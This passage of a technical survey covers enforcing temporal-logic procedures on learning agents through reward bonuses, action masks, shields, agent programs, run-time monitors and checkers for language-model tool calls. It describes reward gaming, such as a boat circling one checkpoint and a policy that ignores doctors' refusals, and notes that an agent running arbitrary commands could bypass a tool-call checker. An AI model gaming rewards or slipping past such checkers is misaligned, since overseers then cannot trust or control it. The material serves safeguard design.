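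Sapientino is an educational game in which a small robot moves over a 5 × 7 grid and beeps to mark a visit to a cell. The grid contains three cells of each of seven colours. The robot observes its position and orientation, while the bolt detects the colour of the cell and whether the robot has just beeped. The robot had to visit the colours in a fixed order, with two cells of each colour required under one specification and all three under another. One robot could move in all four directions, while the other had to turn before changing direction.

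In the cocktail party example, a service robot has access to its own position and the locations of people, drinks and snacks. Without a bolt, it learns only to bring one item to any person by the shortest route. The bolt also has access to each person's identity and age and what they have received. It requires the robot to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The simulation had two guests, two kinds of drink and two kinds of snack.

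| Task | Agent | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks | moves and fires | 5 minutes | learned to clear columns in order |
| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks | only moves | 1 hour | learned to clear columns in order |
| Sapientino, two cells per colour | moves in all directions | 3 minutes | 14 visits, the full score |
| Sapientino, three cells per colour | has to turn | 1 hour | 21 visits, the full score |
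| Cocktail party | serves two guests | 3 minutes | all 4 items served, after about 1 minute |

The hidden assumption holds in Sapientino, because the robot's position determines the colour and its last action determines whether it has beeped. The automaton tracks the relevant visits. The assumption also appears to hold at the party if the same guests always sit in the same places. If guests changed seats between episodes, the robot could not tell an adult from a minor before serving them.

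The assumption fails in Breakout because bricks deflect the ball and the agent's state does not include the bricks. The automaton state can record which columns the agent has cleared, but that does not determine which bricks remain. The agents learned the task anyway, so violating the assumption is not always serious. Adding up rewards over 100 steps may have helped, since it makes the algorithm depend less on estimates for individual states.

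The printed formula for Sapientino is weaker than the description. Its last part is supposed to require a second visit to a cell of the first colour. But it only requires that, for at least one of the three cells, every visit to that cell is followed by a visit to another of the same colour, and a cell that the robot never visits meets this condition automatically. A robot could therefore visit one cell, take another step without beeping, and satisfy the whole fragment. The score of 14 suggests that the experiment used a stricter specification. A path expression would make the omission easier to see, because it would list the second visit as a separate step.

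These experiments show that the agents can learn the required procedures, but not how reliably. De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that training would always find a policy that satisfied the specification. The plots show the average reward and the score of the best policy so far, so they would not reveal whether a later policy was worse. The paper does not report how many violations occurred during training or how much results varied between runs. It also does not compare the bolt with other methods. A comparison with an agent that is given all the propositions directly, for example, would have shown how much the agent loses by not seeing them.

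### When no reward is the right size

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted the bolt to social, legal and ethical norms, keeping the original separation between the agent's task and the rules imposed on it. Their labelling function takes the agent's own state as input, and in the 2024 paper formulas can also refer to the agent's current action. No propositions are hidden in the sense of Theorem 6, so the equivalence result for the ordinary product MDP is enough.

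They first found that rewarding compliance can fail however large the reward is. In their example from 2024, a merchant earns 50 for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it brings to market. A rule forbids it to cut wood, and the bolt pays r at every step where the merchant has not broken the rule. Starting in an area with bandits, it has three options:

- It can collect only ore and sell it.
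- It can also cut wood and sell both.
- It can stay with the bandits, collecting r at each step, until it has taken the maximum damage.

With a discount factor of 0.9, r must be more than 103.14 to make the merchant give up the wood. But it must be less than 59.99 to make the merchant leave the bandits and go to market, so no value works. A different discount factor might solve the problem, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that the current one may already be tuned for the agent's main task.

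If the merchant is penalized for cutting wood instead of rewarded for compliance, it earns nothing by staying with the bandits. By the same calculation, any penalty above 103.14 leads the merchant to sell only ore.

### Duties that arise after a violation

Some rules tell the agent what to do after it has broken another rule. A clinic might forbid the agent from uploading a record without a fresh update, and require it to tell a nurse if it does so anyway. Philosophers of law and ethics call the second rule a contrary-to-duty obligation.

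If the designer joins the two rules with "and" in a single formula, the second has no effect, because the first violation makes the formula false and informing the nurse cannot make it true again. If each rule has its own penalty, the agent can still avoid the second penalty after the first violation by informing the nurse.

Neufeld and colleagues tested this with a merchant that should avoid dangerous areas but hand over its goods if attacked there. The penalty was 5 for entering such an area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods during an attack. The merchant had to pass through the first dangerous area and gave up its goods there. It then avoided the second, even though the route through it offered more resources. Avoiding the second area depended on the reset described earlier, because without it the merchant would have received no further penalty for entering.

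Exceptions work in a similar way. In another test, the merchant was penalized by 100 for cutting wood but got the 100 back if it was not yet carrying any. It cut wood exactly once. A third test penalized the merchant by 50 if it failed to reach the market before sunset, and the merchant took a shorter but less profitable route. In each case the merchant trained for 5,000 episodes. The paper shows the resulting routes, which illustrate the behaviour but do not show how often training produces it.

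### Choosing penalties for several norms

Robohub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) lists several problems with this method besides its reliance on trial and error. Conflicts between norms are hard to resolve, changing the norms requires retraining, and the best policy is not guaranteed to minimize violations.

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues calculated penalties with a multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) algorithm that treats each norm as a separate objective. The algorithm learns a separate value for each objective instead of combining all rewards and penalties into one number. It then computes all policies that are optimal for some combination of penalties and derives the required penalties from them. Neufeld and colleagues reported in 2026 that this took up to 256 GB of memory for just two norms in a fairly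 small environment.

The 2026 paper turned to neural networks and measured how often trained agents broke the norms. The agents played Pac-Man, in which the player eats food in a maze and can earn 200 extra points for eating a ghost. One norm forbade eating ghosts, and another required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. Some agents were trained with deep Q-networks (DQN), a neural version of Q-learning, and others with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. The table gives average violations per game, over 20 trained policies and 10,000 games for each.

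| Norms in force | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten despite the ban | Failures to eat a ghost in time | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | DQN | 3.71 | 0.65 | 84% |
| none | PPO | 3.64 | 0.73 | 85% |
| eat no ghosts | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% |
| eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% |
| eat a ghost in time | DQN | – | 0.12 | 82% |
| eat a ghost in time | PPO | – | 0.06 | 83% |
| both | DQN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 18% |
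| both | PPO | 1.03 | 0.04 | 82% |

The ban on eating ghosts almost eliminated violations, but the agents gave up the extra points and their average scores fell by more than 40%. When the ban was combined with a conflicting, higher-priority duty to eat a ghost, the PPO agents usually ate one ghost, as the duty required, and rarely more. The DQN agents usually avoided ghosts, often failed to fulfill the duty, and lost most of their games. The choice of learning algorithm can therefore matter as much as the specification.

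The Pac-Man tests also included a duty that applied only after a violation. An agent that had eaten a ghost had to stop for one turn. The DQN agents ate a ghost in most games but had no recorded violations of this duty.

To find suitable penalties, Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 combinations for each set of norms and trained five policies per combination. The longest training runs took about five hours per policy on one processor core, so a search with runs of that length takes roughly 2,500 core-hours per set of norms.

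## Blocking actions that the procedure does not allow

A reward leaves every action available, so the agent can still break the procedure. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) monitors rules with automata and penalizes violations during training. This consistently reduced violations in two simulated environments, but it does not remove the risk. To prevent violations entirely, the designer has to remove the forbidden action before the agent can take it.

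### Masking with the automaton

An action mask sits between the policy and the environment. At each step, it looks up where every action would take the automaton and removes the actions after which acceptance is out of reach. For the stricter patient-record procedure, which requires a new update before each upload, this leaves very little choice:

| Automaton state | Situation | Allowed actions |
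|---|---|---|
| q0 | nothing outstanding | check |
| q1 | update due | update |
| q2 | upload possible | check, upload |

The sink q3 is missing because the agent never reaches it. In the earlier example with five steps and four actions per step, a random agent needed about 1,024 episodes to complete the procedure once. With a mask, it succeeds in the first episode because only one action is left at each step. The agent only has to learn the choices that the procedure leaves open, such as how many patients to see before an upload.

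Q-learning needs one small change, which is to ignore blocked actions when taking the maximum over the next actions. The agent never tries these actions, so their values stay at the initial estimate. If every step gives a reward of −1 and all values start at zero, a blocked action will soon have the highest value in its state, and including it in the maximum would spread the error to earlier states.

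A mask can also leave the agent with no allowed action. If the clinic's agent cannot check an empty room, it has no allowed action in q0 until a patient arrives, so the formula has to permit idle steps. But then the mask doesn't force the agent to finish, because the agent can wait forever with an update outstanding without making acceptance impossible. When episodes have a fixed length, the designer can make the mask also depend on the number of steps left. It then allows a check in q0 only if at least three steps remain, for the check, the update and the upload.

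### When the environment can interfere

The mask described so far allows an action if some continuation leads to acceptance, but that continuation may depend on chance. Suppose the clinic's record system sometimes rejects an update. The agent must then write the record on a paper form at the next step, and it must already have the form because it may not leave the patient to fetch one. To keep the automaton small, the example has the agent upload the record after every patient and file the form with it, used or unused.

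| State | Situation | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| q0 (start, accepting) | nothing outstanding, no form | check → q1; fetch a form → r0 |
| q1 | patient checked, no form | update → q2 if it succeeds, q3 if it fails |
| q2 | record written, not uploaded | upload → q0 |
| r0 (accepting) | nothing outstanding, form in hand | check → r1 |
| r1 | patient checked, form in hand | update → q2 if it succeeds, r2 if it fails |
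| r2 | update failed, form in hand | write on the form → q2 |
| q3 | procedure broken | nothing repairs it |

All other steps lead to q3. The simple mask allows a check in q0, because a successful update would lead from q1 to q2 and on to an upload. If the update fails, the agent is in the sink, where no mask can undo the mistake of checking the patient without a form.

To find such mistakes, De Giacomo and Vardi treat the automaton as a game. One player, the controller, chooses the agent's actions. The other, the environment, decides everything the agent does not control, here whether an update succeeds. For a set E of states, the controllable preimage contains every state in which the agent has an action that leads into E whatever the environment does:

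Pre(E) = {s : for some action Y and every response X, δ(s, (X, Y)) ∈ E}

The calculation begins with the accepting states and keeps adding the preimage until nothing changes:

| Round | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | q0, r0 | accepting |
| 1 | q2 | an upload leads to q0 |
| 2 | r2 | writing on the form leads to q2 |
| 3 | r1 | an update leads to q2 or r2, both already in the set |
| 4 | none | from q1, an update may lead to q3 |

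The result is the safe set. The mask now allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this set. In q0, it blocks the check and lets the agent fetch a form, so the agent always has one before it sees a patient. This requirement follows from the other rules, although it is not written explicitly.

Solving the game takes time proportional to the number of automaton states. Building the automaton takes most of the computation. De Giacomo and Vardi prove that the whole problem, starting from a formula, is complete for doubly exponential time, so every algorithm for it takes that long in the worst case.

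De Giacomo and Vardi's strategy generator also uses the rounds. It allows only actions that lead to states added in an earlier round, so the agent gets closer to acceptance with every step. If the formula permitted idle steps, the safe set alone would let the agent wait in r1 indefinitely, while the generator would make it update. But the generator would also rule out harmless detours, such as seeing a second patient before the upload in the original procedure, so a designer could switch to it only when a deadline approaches.

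An implementation of the method has to use the right order of moves. In the preimage, the agent commits to an action before the environment responds. In De Giacomo and Vardi's definition of a strategy, the agent may use the environment's choice at the same step to choose its action. If the task were to call a coin toss, the agent would always win under that definition but could never be sure of winning under the preimage. The preimage has the right order for an update that may fail, because the agent learns the outcome only after trying the update.

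The game also leaves out probabilities. Suppose there are no paper forms, but the agent may retry a failed update any number of times, and each attempt fails with probability 0.1. The agent will almost certainly succeed eventually. But in the game, the environment can reject every attempt, so q1 is not in the safe set and the mask blocks the agent from checking anyone. The designer can put q1 back in the set by assuming that at most three attempts in a row fail. If failures are independent, this assumption is wrong for one update in 10,000.

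### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds such assumptions into the mask from the start. A shield is a finite-state machine computed from two automata. One describes the rule, and the other, called the abstraction, describes what the environment may do. The abstraction can be much coarser than the real environment. The algorithm forms the product of the two automata, solves the game on it, and keeps the actions that lead into the safe set whatever the next observation is.

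The rule has to be a safety specification, which means that every violation happens at an identifiable step. For example, "never upload without a fresh update" is a safety specification, but "upload eventually" is one only if it comes with a deadline.

The paper's main example is a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out whether it is open or closed. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The agent should also save energy, but it is not told how consumption depends on the water level.

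The product game has 602 states. Under its solution, the agent may not open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres and bring the level to 100. The agent may close the valve only at 4 litres or more, since the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. A less precise abstraction would make the shield stricter. For example, if the designer knew only that the inflow is at most 5 litres per second, the agent could not open the valve above 84 litres.

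Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. If the real environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won and the guarantee no longer holds.

A shield can work before or after the agent's choice. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe, which also works for an agent whose policy no longer changes. When the shield replaces an action during training, the learning algorithm can either penalize the proposed action or credit it with the replacement's reward. The second option gives the agent no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones.

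The agent can also give the shield a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If the shield rejects some of them, the algorithm can update several values after a single step.

| Task | Rule | Time to build the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | no collisions, at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | no penalties for violations, often faster learning |
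| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid | no collisions with walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | best path found only when the agent ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones |
| Simulated car | no collisions with walls | 2 seconds | no crashes, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | not reported | no violations, about the same score |
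| Water tank | the limits above | less than 1 second | best policy reached much sooner |

The designers used a precise model of the environment in the grid examples. With such a model, one could often plan directly instead of learning, so the tank and the car are better evidence for the method. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) objects that shielding requires the agent to observe the entire decision process to build the game. Its own method predicts unsafe actions while the agent is learning and restricts exploration accordingly. Alshiekh and colleagues require only an abstraction that covers what matters for the rule, but they call the need for a model the main downside of their approach. They consider a model unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

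### Writing the mask by hand

A designer without a model can specify directly when each action is allowed. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, do this with one formula per action, written in the past-time logic described earlier. The stricter patient-record procedure needs only the previous step:

| Action | Allowed when |
|---|---|
| check | ¬a (the last action was not a check) |
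| update | a (the last action was a check) |
| upload | b (the last action was an update) |

Formulas about the past have smaller automata than formulas about the future. The mask therefore enlarges the state space at most exponentially in the length of the formula, while a shield built from a formula about the future can be doubly exponential in size.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that masks of this kind can block the same actions as any shield if they have access to the same information, including the state of the shield's abstraction. However, the designer of a hand-written mask has to notice that the agent should fetch a form before it checks a patient, whereas the algorithm finds this out for a shield.

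The water tank shows how easily that goes wrong. Varricchione and colleagues take over the limits of 4 and 93 litres from the shield and write, with Y for "at the previous step":

open: level ≤ 93 ∧ (closed → Y closed ∧ Y Y closed)

close: level ≥ 4 ∧ (opened → Y opened ∧ Y Y opened)

Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 95. It has to keep the valve open for two more seconds, but the first formula now forbids this because the level is above 93. The second forbids closing the valve because it has been open for only one second. Read literally, the mask leaves no action at all. The limit of 93 should apply only when the agent opens a closed valve. While the valve is already open, 97 is low enough:

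open: (opened ∧ level ≤ 97) ∨ (level ≤ 93 ∧ closed ∧ Y closed ∧ Y Y closed)

The formula for closing needs the same repair, with 2 litres as the limit for a valve that is already closed. Varricchione and colleagues assume throughout that at least one action is always available. A designer can test this assumption before training by running the mask on a model of the environment, or at least on many random traces.

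Their main theorem is that, under masking, the agent can still learn the best policy among those that respect the mask. The policy may use the agent's own state and the truth values of all parts of the formulas. Unlike a restraining bolt, the mask therefore reveals the propositions themselves. At the cocktail party, the robot would learn whether the guest in front of it is a minor. If the clinic hides such facts from the agent and passes on only the list of allowed actions, the theorem no longer applies.

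Another experiment used the party, this time with four guests. The mask let the robot serve a guest an item only if the guest had not yet received one of that kind, and it never let the robot serve alcohol to a minor. The mask did not make the robot serve anyone, so the agent still received a reward for deliveries. In ten runs of 4,000 episodes, the masked agent learned to complete all four deliveries sooner than an agent with a restraining bolt. The mask rules out violations, whereas the agent with the bolt had a median of 164.5.

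In another experiment, a boat is supposed to sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and arriving at a checkpoint from the correct side adds 3. An agent can exploit this by moving back and forth across one checkpoint, for a net gain of 1 every two steps. Ordinary Q-learning learned to do this and made no progress around the track. With a mask that allowed each direction only after certain checkpoints, the agent reached the maximum score of 100. The mask solved the problem without changing the reward, though changing the reward might also have worked.

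### Removing the mask after training

In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested whether an agent learns to follow a rule on its own if a mask prevents it from ever breaking that rule during training. They describe forbidden behaviour with regular expressions, so the automaton accepts when the agent has broken a rule. The agent maximizes its reward while keeping the number of violations, or some other cost, below a limit. They block actions when the limit is zero and use penalties when it is higher.

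In their blocking method, the agent picks its preferred action, and the program works out the automaton's next state. If this state would be a violation, the program tries the agent's next-best action, and so on. Looking only one step ahead is enough when every state offers some action that avoids a violation, as in their experiments. It would fail in the clinic with the paper forms, where the agent has to avoid a violation two steps ahead.

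One rule for Atari games forbade four moves in a row in the same direction. The table gives violations per 100 steps after training:

| Game | No constraint | Penalty with the fewest violations | Blocking during training only | Blocking after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 13.59 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 9.74 | 2.71 | 8.30 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.88 | 5.39 | 14.62 | 0 |

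The last column applies whether or not the program also blocked actions during training. When the program stopped blocking, most violations came back in Seaquest, and Space Invaders had more violations than without any constraint. The comparison is a little unfair, because Quint and colleagues chose the settings for blocking to maximize the game score and those for penalties to minimize violations. Still, the result makes sense, because a forbidden action has no consequences while the mask is on, so the agent has no experience from which to learn that it is forbidden. Penalties provide that experience. A designer who wants an agent that behaves well without the mask should combine blocking with penalties, and otherwise keep the mask on.

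Blocking can also make an agent worse at its task if the rule is poor. In Breakout, Quint and colleagues required the paddle to stay close to the ball, as a cautious human player might. An agent with the rule enforced during and after training scored 218 on average. An agent without the rule scored 272, and one with the rule enforced only during training scored 282.

### Programs with open choices

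A mask starts from everything the agent can do and removes the forbidden actions. The designer can instead use the procedure as the agent's controller. The procedure then runs like an ordinary program, and the agent decides only when it reaches a choice, where it learns which option is best.

In 1997, Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell proposed hierarchies of abstract machines, which limit a learning agent to the actions that a partly specified procedure allows. Each machine is a small automaton whose states either carry out an action, call another machine, offer a choice that the agent learns to make, or return to the machine that called it. In 2002, David Andre and Russell presented ALisp, which adds such choices to the programming language Lisp, so the rest of the program can use ordinary variables and functions. Decision-theoretic Golog, introduced in 2000, also lets programs leave choices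 open, but it makes them by planning with known probabilities instead of learning.

The patient-record program has one open choice. After an update, the agent can either see another patient or upload. The learning algorithm needs values only for this choice, not for every action at every step. Let m be the point in the program and u the option that the agent takes there. If the program reaches its next choice k steps later, the update is

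Q(s, m, u) ← Q(s, m, u) + α [r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k max Q(s′, m′, u′) − Q(s, m, u)]

This is Q-learning with steps of different lengths. If another patient is always waiting, k is 2 when the agent chooses to see a patient (check, update) and 3 when it chooses to upload (upload, check, update).

Parr, Andre and Russell's methods aim for the best policy among those that follow the program, which need not be the best policy overall. A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Let each uploaded record earn 10 and each upload cost 6, with a discount factor of 0.9 and patients always waiting. An agent that uploads after every n patients earns 10n − 6 every 2n + 1 steps:

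| Patients per upload | Discounted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 22.4 |
| 3 | 24.4 |
| 4 | 23.9 |

The best policy that follows the program uploads after three patients. The agent can only make this choice if its state includes the number of records waiting for upload. An agent without the program can skip the checks, fill in five records without seeing anyone, and upload them, which is worth 55.4, about 31 more than the best policy that follows the program. More training would not close this gap, because it results from following the procedure. If the designer rewarded compliance instead of using a program, the bonus would have to be large enough to make up the difference.

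Optimality is defined the same way for masks. If a mask and a program allow exactly the same traces, the best policy is the same for both. A mask is easier to add to an existing agent, but a program reduces the number of decisions, which helps most when a procedure has long stretches with no choice.

### Programs in an uncooperative environment

A program can get stuck, just like an agent restricted by a simple mask. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2025) combines Golog programs with the kind of game described above. Each action belongs to either the agent or the environment. The environment can act several times in a row, which suits settings where, for example, customers can place orders at any time. The goal is a policy that completes the program and satisfies an LTLf formula whatever the environment does. There are no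 rewards, so all policies that achieve this are equally good.

In one example, a robot moves boxes between two shelves in a warehouse. The environment may make it drop a box, which breaks everything fragile inside unless the box contains bubble wrap. The robot has to add the wrap before it picks up the box, just as the clinic's agent has to fetch a form before it knows whether it will need one. Nobody knows at the start whether the contents are fragile. However, Hofmann and Claßen define a policy as a function of the actual world, so the policy may skip the wrap when nothing in the box can break, whereas a robot that cannot look inside would have to add the wrap every time.

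The algorithm builds a graph that combines what remains of the program and the formula with the relevant facts about the world. It then guesses which successful final states the agent can rely on reaching, and works backwards from them. It ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Task | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher robot | 1 room, 1 dish | 2.6 seconds |
| Dishwasher robot | 1 room, 2 dishes | 155 seconds |
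| Dishwasher robot | 3 rooms, 1 dish | 31 minutes |
| Dishwasher robot | 2 rooms, 2 dishes | not finished after 2 hours |
| Warehouse robot | 1 box | 12 seconds |
| Warehouse robot | 2 boxes | 3.7 hours |
| Warehouse robot | 3 boxes | not finished after 4 hours |

These times are long because the method reasons about worlds where the number of objects, for example in the boxes, is unknown. If the clinic can list its patients and rooms in advance, a propositional method is better.

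Real procedures often involve time as well. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) describes a logistics robot whose camera takes a while to start but can disturb a machine's light barrier if it stays on. The controller therefore has to switch the camera on early enough and switch it off when the robot does not need it. Hofmann shows how to construct a controller that follows a Golog program and meets such timing constraints, but reports that the approach does not scale well. A second method makes simplifying assumptions so that existing tools for timed automata can solve the problem.

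### Language-model agents

A language model that works with tools also produces a trace, in which each step is a tool call, such as `update_record(patient=17)`, together with its result. The detector is much simpler than for a robot with a camera, because a program can read the tool's name and arguments directly. A checker can also use the arguments to catch an agent that checks one patient and updates another's record. It can start a separate automaton for each patient number that appears, so the designer does not need a list of patients in advance.

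The designer can put a procedure in three places. The simplest is the prompt, which needs no automaton and can include instructions that are hard to formalize, such as "be thorough". But the model may skip a step. If it follows each step with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it completes a 20-step procedure without a mistake 82% of the time. SOPBench, a benchmark from 2025, measures compliance by giving agents written operating procedures for customer service and automatically checking their tool calls.

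A program outside the model can enforce the procedure instead. It can work like a post-posed shield, looking up the automaton's next state for each call the model proposes, then carrying out the call or refusing it with an explanation. It can also work like a preemptive shield and offer the model only the tools that are currently allowed. AgentSpec, also from 2025, is a language for run-time rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user.

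Enforcement works only if every relevant action goes through the checker. An agent that can run arbitrary commands may upload a file without calling the upload tool, and the automaton would not register the upload. The checker should also wait for the result of a call before it moves the automaton. Otherwise, a failed update would count as an update, and the agent could upload an outdated record. If an update can fail, the checker needs the safe set for the same reason the clinic's mask does.

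Finally, the designer can train the model with a reward that depends on the automaton. The model then tends to follow the procedure even where nobody enforces it, and makes fewer calls that the checker would refuse. But a change in the procedure requires more training, whereas an edited prompt or a new automaton takes effect immediately. The designer can also combine all three methods, so that training and the prompt make violations rarer and the checker stops the remaining ones that show up in the tool calls.

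### Choosing between reward, mask and program

| Approach | Suitable when | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | occasional violations are tolerable, or the agent has to weigh the procedure against other goals | a bonus or penalty of the right size |
| Mask | a single violation is unacceptable and the rule leaves many choices open | a reliable detector, an action that is always allowed, and a model if the environment can interfere |
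| Program | the procedure determines most steps and only a few choices remain | a complete procedure, including what to do when a step fails |

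## Testing the specification and the trained agent

A designer has to test whether the formula describes the intended procedure and whether the trained agent follows it. It makes sense to test the formula first, because an agent trained on the wrong one has to be retrained.

### Checking the specification

Suppose an agent that wants to change a patient's dose has to request approval from a doctor, wait for the reply, and then either change the dose or withdraw the request. Let r stand for the request, w for waiting, x for changing the dose and d for withdrawing. The agent does exactly one of these at each step. A first attempt at the formula is

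`⟨r; w*; (x + d)⟩end`

The designer first checks that some trace satisfies the formula, which requires a path in the compiled automaton from its starting state to an accepting state. Here the trace {r} {x} follows such a path. If no such path exists, a common cause is the mistake described earlier with tests at the end of the trace.

The next check is to list the shortest accepted traces and look for unwanted ones. Here they are {r} {x} and {r} {d}. The trace {r} {x} is unwanted because the agent changes the dose without waiting for a reply. For the patient-record formula, the same list contains an upload on its own, which exposes the loophole of repeated uploads. To require at least one step of waiting, the designer writes

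`⟨r; w; w*; (x + d)⟩end`

The shortest traces are now {r} {w} {x} and {r} {w} {d}, and both look harmless.

Suppose the clinic also has a safety rule that the agent never changes a dose without approval. The rule is `[true*; (x ∧ ¬ok)]ff`, where `ok` means "the doctor has approved". Every trace that the procedure accepts should also satisfy this rule. To check this, a program runs the two automata side by side and searches for a reachable pair of states in which the procedure's automaton accepts and the rule's automaton rejects. The procedure has five states and the rule has two, so the program examines at most ten pairs. It finds the trace {r} {w} {x}, with `ok` false throughout. The list of short traces did not reveal this violation because `ok` does not occur in the procedure's formula, so the listed traces did not include it.

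The designer therefore adds the condition:

`⟨r; while ¬ok do w; if ok then x else d⟩end`

This version passes the inclusion check if the program is given the constraint that the agent takes only one action per step. Without that constraint, the program reports a trace whose first step contains both r and x.

The last check is whether each branch can be reached. For the withdrawal, the designer adds `∧ ⟨true*; d⟩tt` to the formula and looks for a trace that satisfies both parts. There is none. The loop ends only when the doctor approves, so the `else` branch never applies, and an agent whose doctor says no has to wait forever. The formula needs another proposition, `ans`, for "a reply has arrived":

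`⟨r; while ¬ans do w; if ok then x else d⟩end`

After every repair, the designer should run all the checks again. The list of shortest traces now contains `{r, ans, ok} {ans, ok, x}`, in which the approval predates the request. If last week's reply is still on file, the agent can use it to change today's dose. Replacing `r` with `(r ∧ ¬ans)` prevents this, and the revised version passes all four checks.

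These checks cover every logically possible trace, but the training environment may produce only some of them. If the simulated doctor approves every request, the agent never practises withdrawing. The designer should also count how often each transition of the automaton occurs during training.

### How often the agent follows the procedure

Once training is over, the designer fixes the policy, switches off random exploration and measures the probability that a run satisfies the formula. If the transition probabilities are known, this is a calculation on the product MDP. Let p(s, q) be the probability of eventual success from environment state s and automaton state q. It is 1 when a run ends in an accepting state and 0 in the sink. Elsewhere it is the average over the possible next states:

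p(s, q) = Σ P(s′, q′ | s, q) p(s′, q′)

Suppose that, before each of the agent's choices, an outstanding reply arrives with probability 0.2, and that the agent always handles a reply correctly. While there is no reply, it waits with probability 0.95 and changes the dose with probability 0.05. The probability of success after the request is then

p = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 × p

which gives p ≈ 0.83. A 5% error rate per step of waiting breaks the procedure in one run out of six.

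Without a model, the designer has to estimate p from fresh runs. If 833 of 1,000 runs satisfy the formula, the 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 86%. To show with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the procedure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, the designer needs about 3,000 runs without a single violation.

The probability of success belongs next to the expected reward in any report on the agent, because the two can rank policies differently. Suppose the agent earns 20 for changing the dose and a bonus of 10 for a run that satisfies the procedure. The doctor approves half of all requests. Ignoring discounting, two policies compare as follows:

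| Policy | Runs that satisfy the procedure | Average bonus | Average reward for changing the dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| follows the doctor's reply | 100% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| waits for the reply, then always changes the dose | 50% | 5 | 20 | 25 |

A learning algorithm that works as intended will find the second policy, and the reward curve for that policy will look better than the curve for an agent that follows the specified procedure. The bonus would have to exceed 20 to reverse the ranking.

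A single average can also hide where the violations occur. If the doctor approved 95% of requests, the disobedient policy would satisfy the procedure in 95% of runs while ignoring every refusal. Measuring each branch separately would show 100% compliance after an approval and 0% after a refusal.

### Verdicts during a run

After training, a monitor can check the agent's behaviour during a run and raise an alarm before the run ends. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014), in *Monitoring Business Metaconstraints Based on LTL and LDL for Finite Traces*, developed such monitors for business processes and added them to ProM, a software suite for analysing processes. At each step, the monitor reports one of the four verdicts on unfinished traces described earlier.

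A program can work out the verdict for every automaton state in advance. It searches backwards from the accepting states to find all states that can still lead to acceptance, and does the same for rejection.

| Verdict | Automaton state |
|---|---|
| satisfied for good | accepts, and no rejecting state is reachable |
| satisfied for now | accepts, but a rejecting state is reachable |
| violated for now | rejects, but an accepting state is reachable |
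| violated for good | rejects, and no accepting state is reachable |

During the run, the monitor only looks up the current state. In the final version of the approval procedure, the verdict is "violated for now" until the agent changes the dose with approval or withdraws after a refusal. It then becomes "satisfied for now", because any further step would violate the formula. If the agent changes the dose before the reply arrives, the verdict is "violated for good". This procedure never gives the fourth verdict, "satisfied for good", but the rule "the agent requests approval at some point", `⟨true*; r⟩tt`, gives it as soon as the agent makes a request.

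The distinction between temporary and permanent violations matters for deciding when to intervene. An alarm for every temporary violation would go off at the start of each run, while an alarm for permanent violations goes off at the step that caused the violation, too late to undo that step but early enough to stop the next one. De Giacomo and colleagues also describe "compensation" constraints, which the monitor checks only after detecting a violation of another constraint. In the clinic, an agent that changed a dose without approval might then have to alert the doctor at once.

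A temporary violation may still be impossible to repair in practice. If the messaging system has failed and no reply can ever arrive, the monitor keeps reporting "violated for now", because it checks the rule without any information about the state of the messaging system. With a time limit on waiting, the violation becomes permanent when the limit passes, and someone will notice it.

### Errors in the labelling function

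All these tests depend on the labelling function. In the office example of Toro Icarte and colleagues, an event such as picking up coffee happens whenever the agent enters a marked cell, so a program can detect it perfectly. A detector that works from camera images or free text makes mistakes, and small error rates add up over a long trace. If the detector misreads each step with probability 0.01, independently of the others, it reads a 50-step trace without error with probability

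0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

If a detector has a 1% chance of misreading each step, errors are independent, and any misreading violates the formula, a flawless agent would appear to follow the procedure in only 60.5% of 50-step traces. With three such detectors, the figure falls to about 22%. To read 99% of 50-step traces correctly, a single detector can make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

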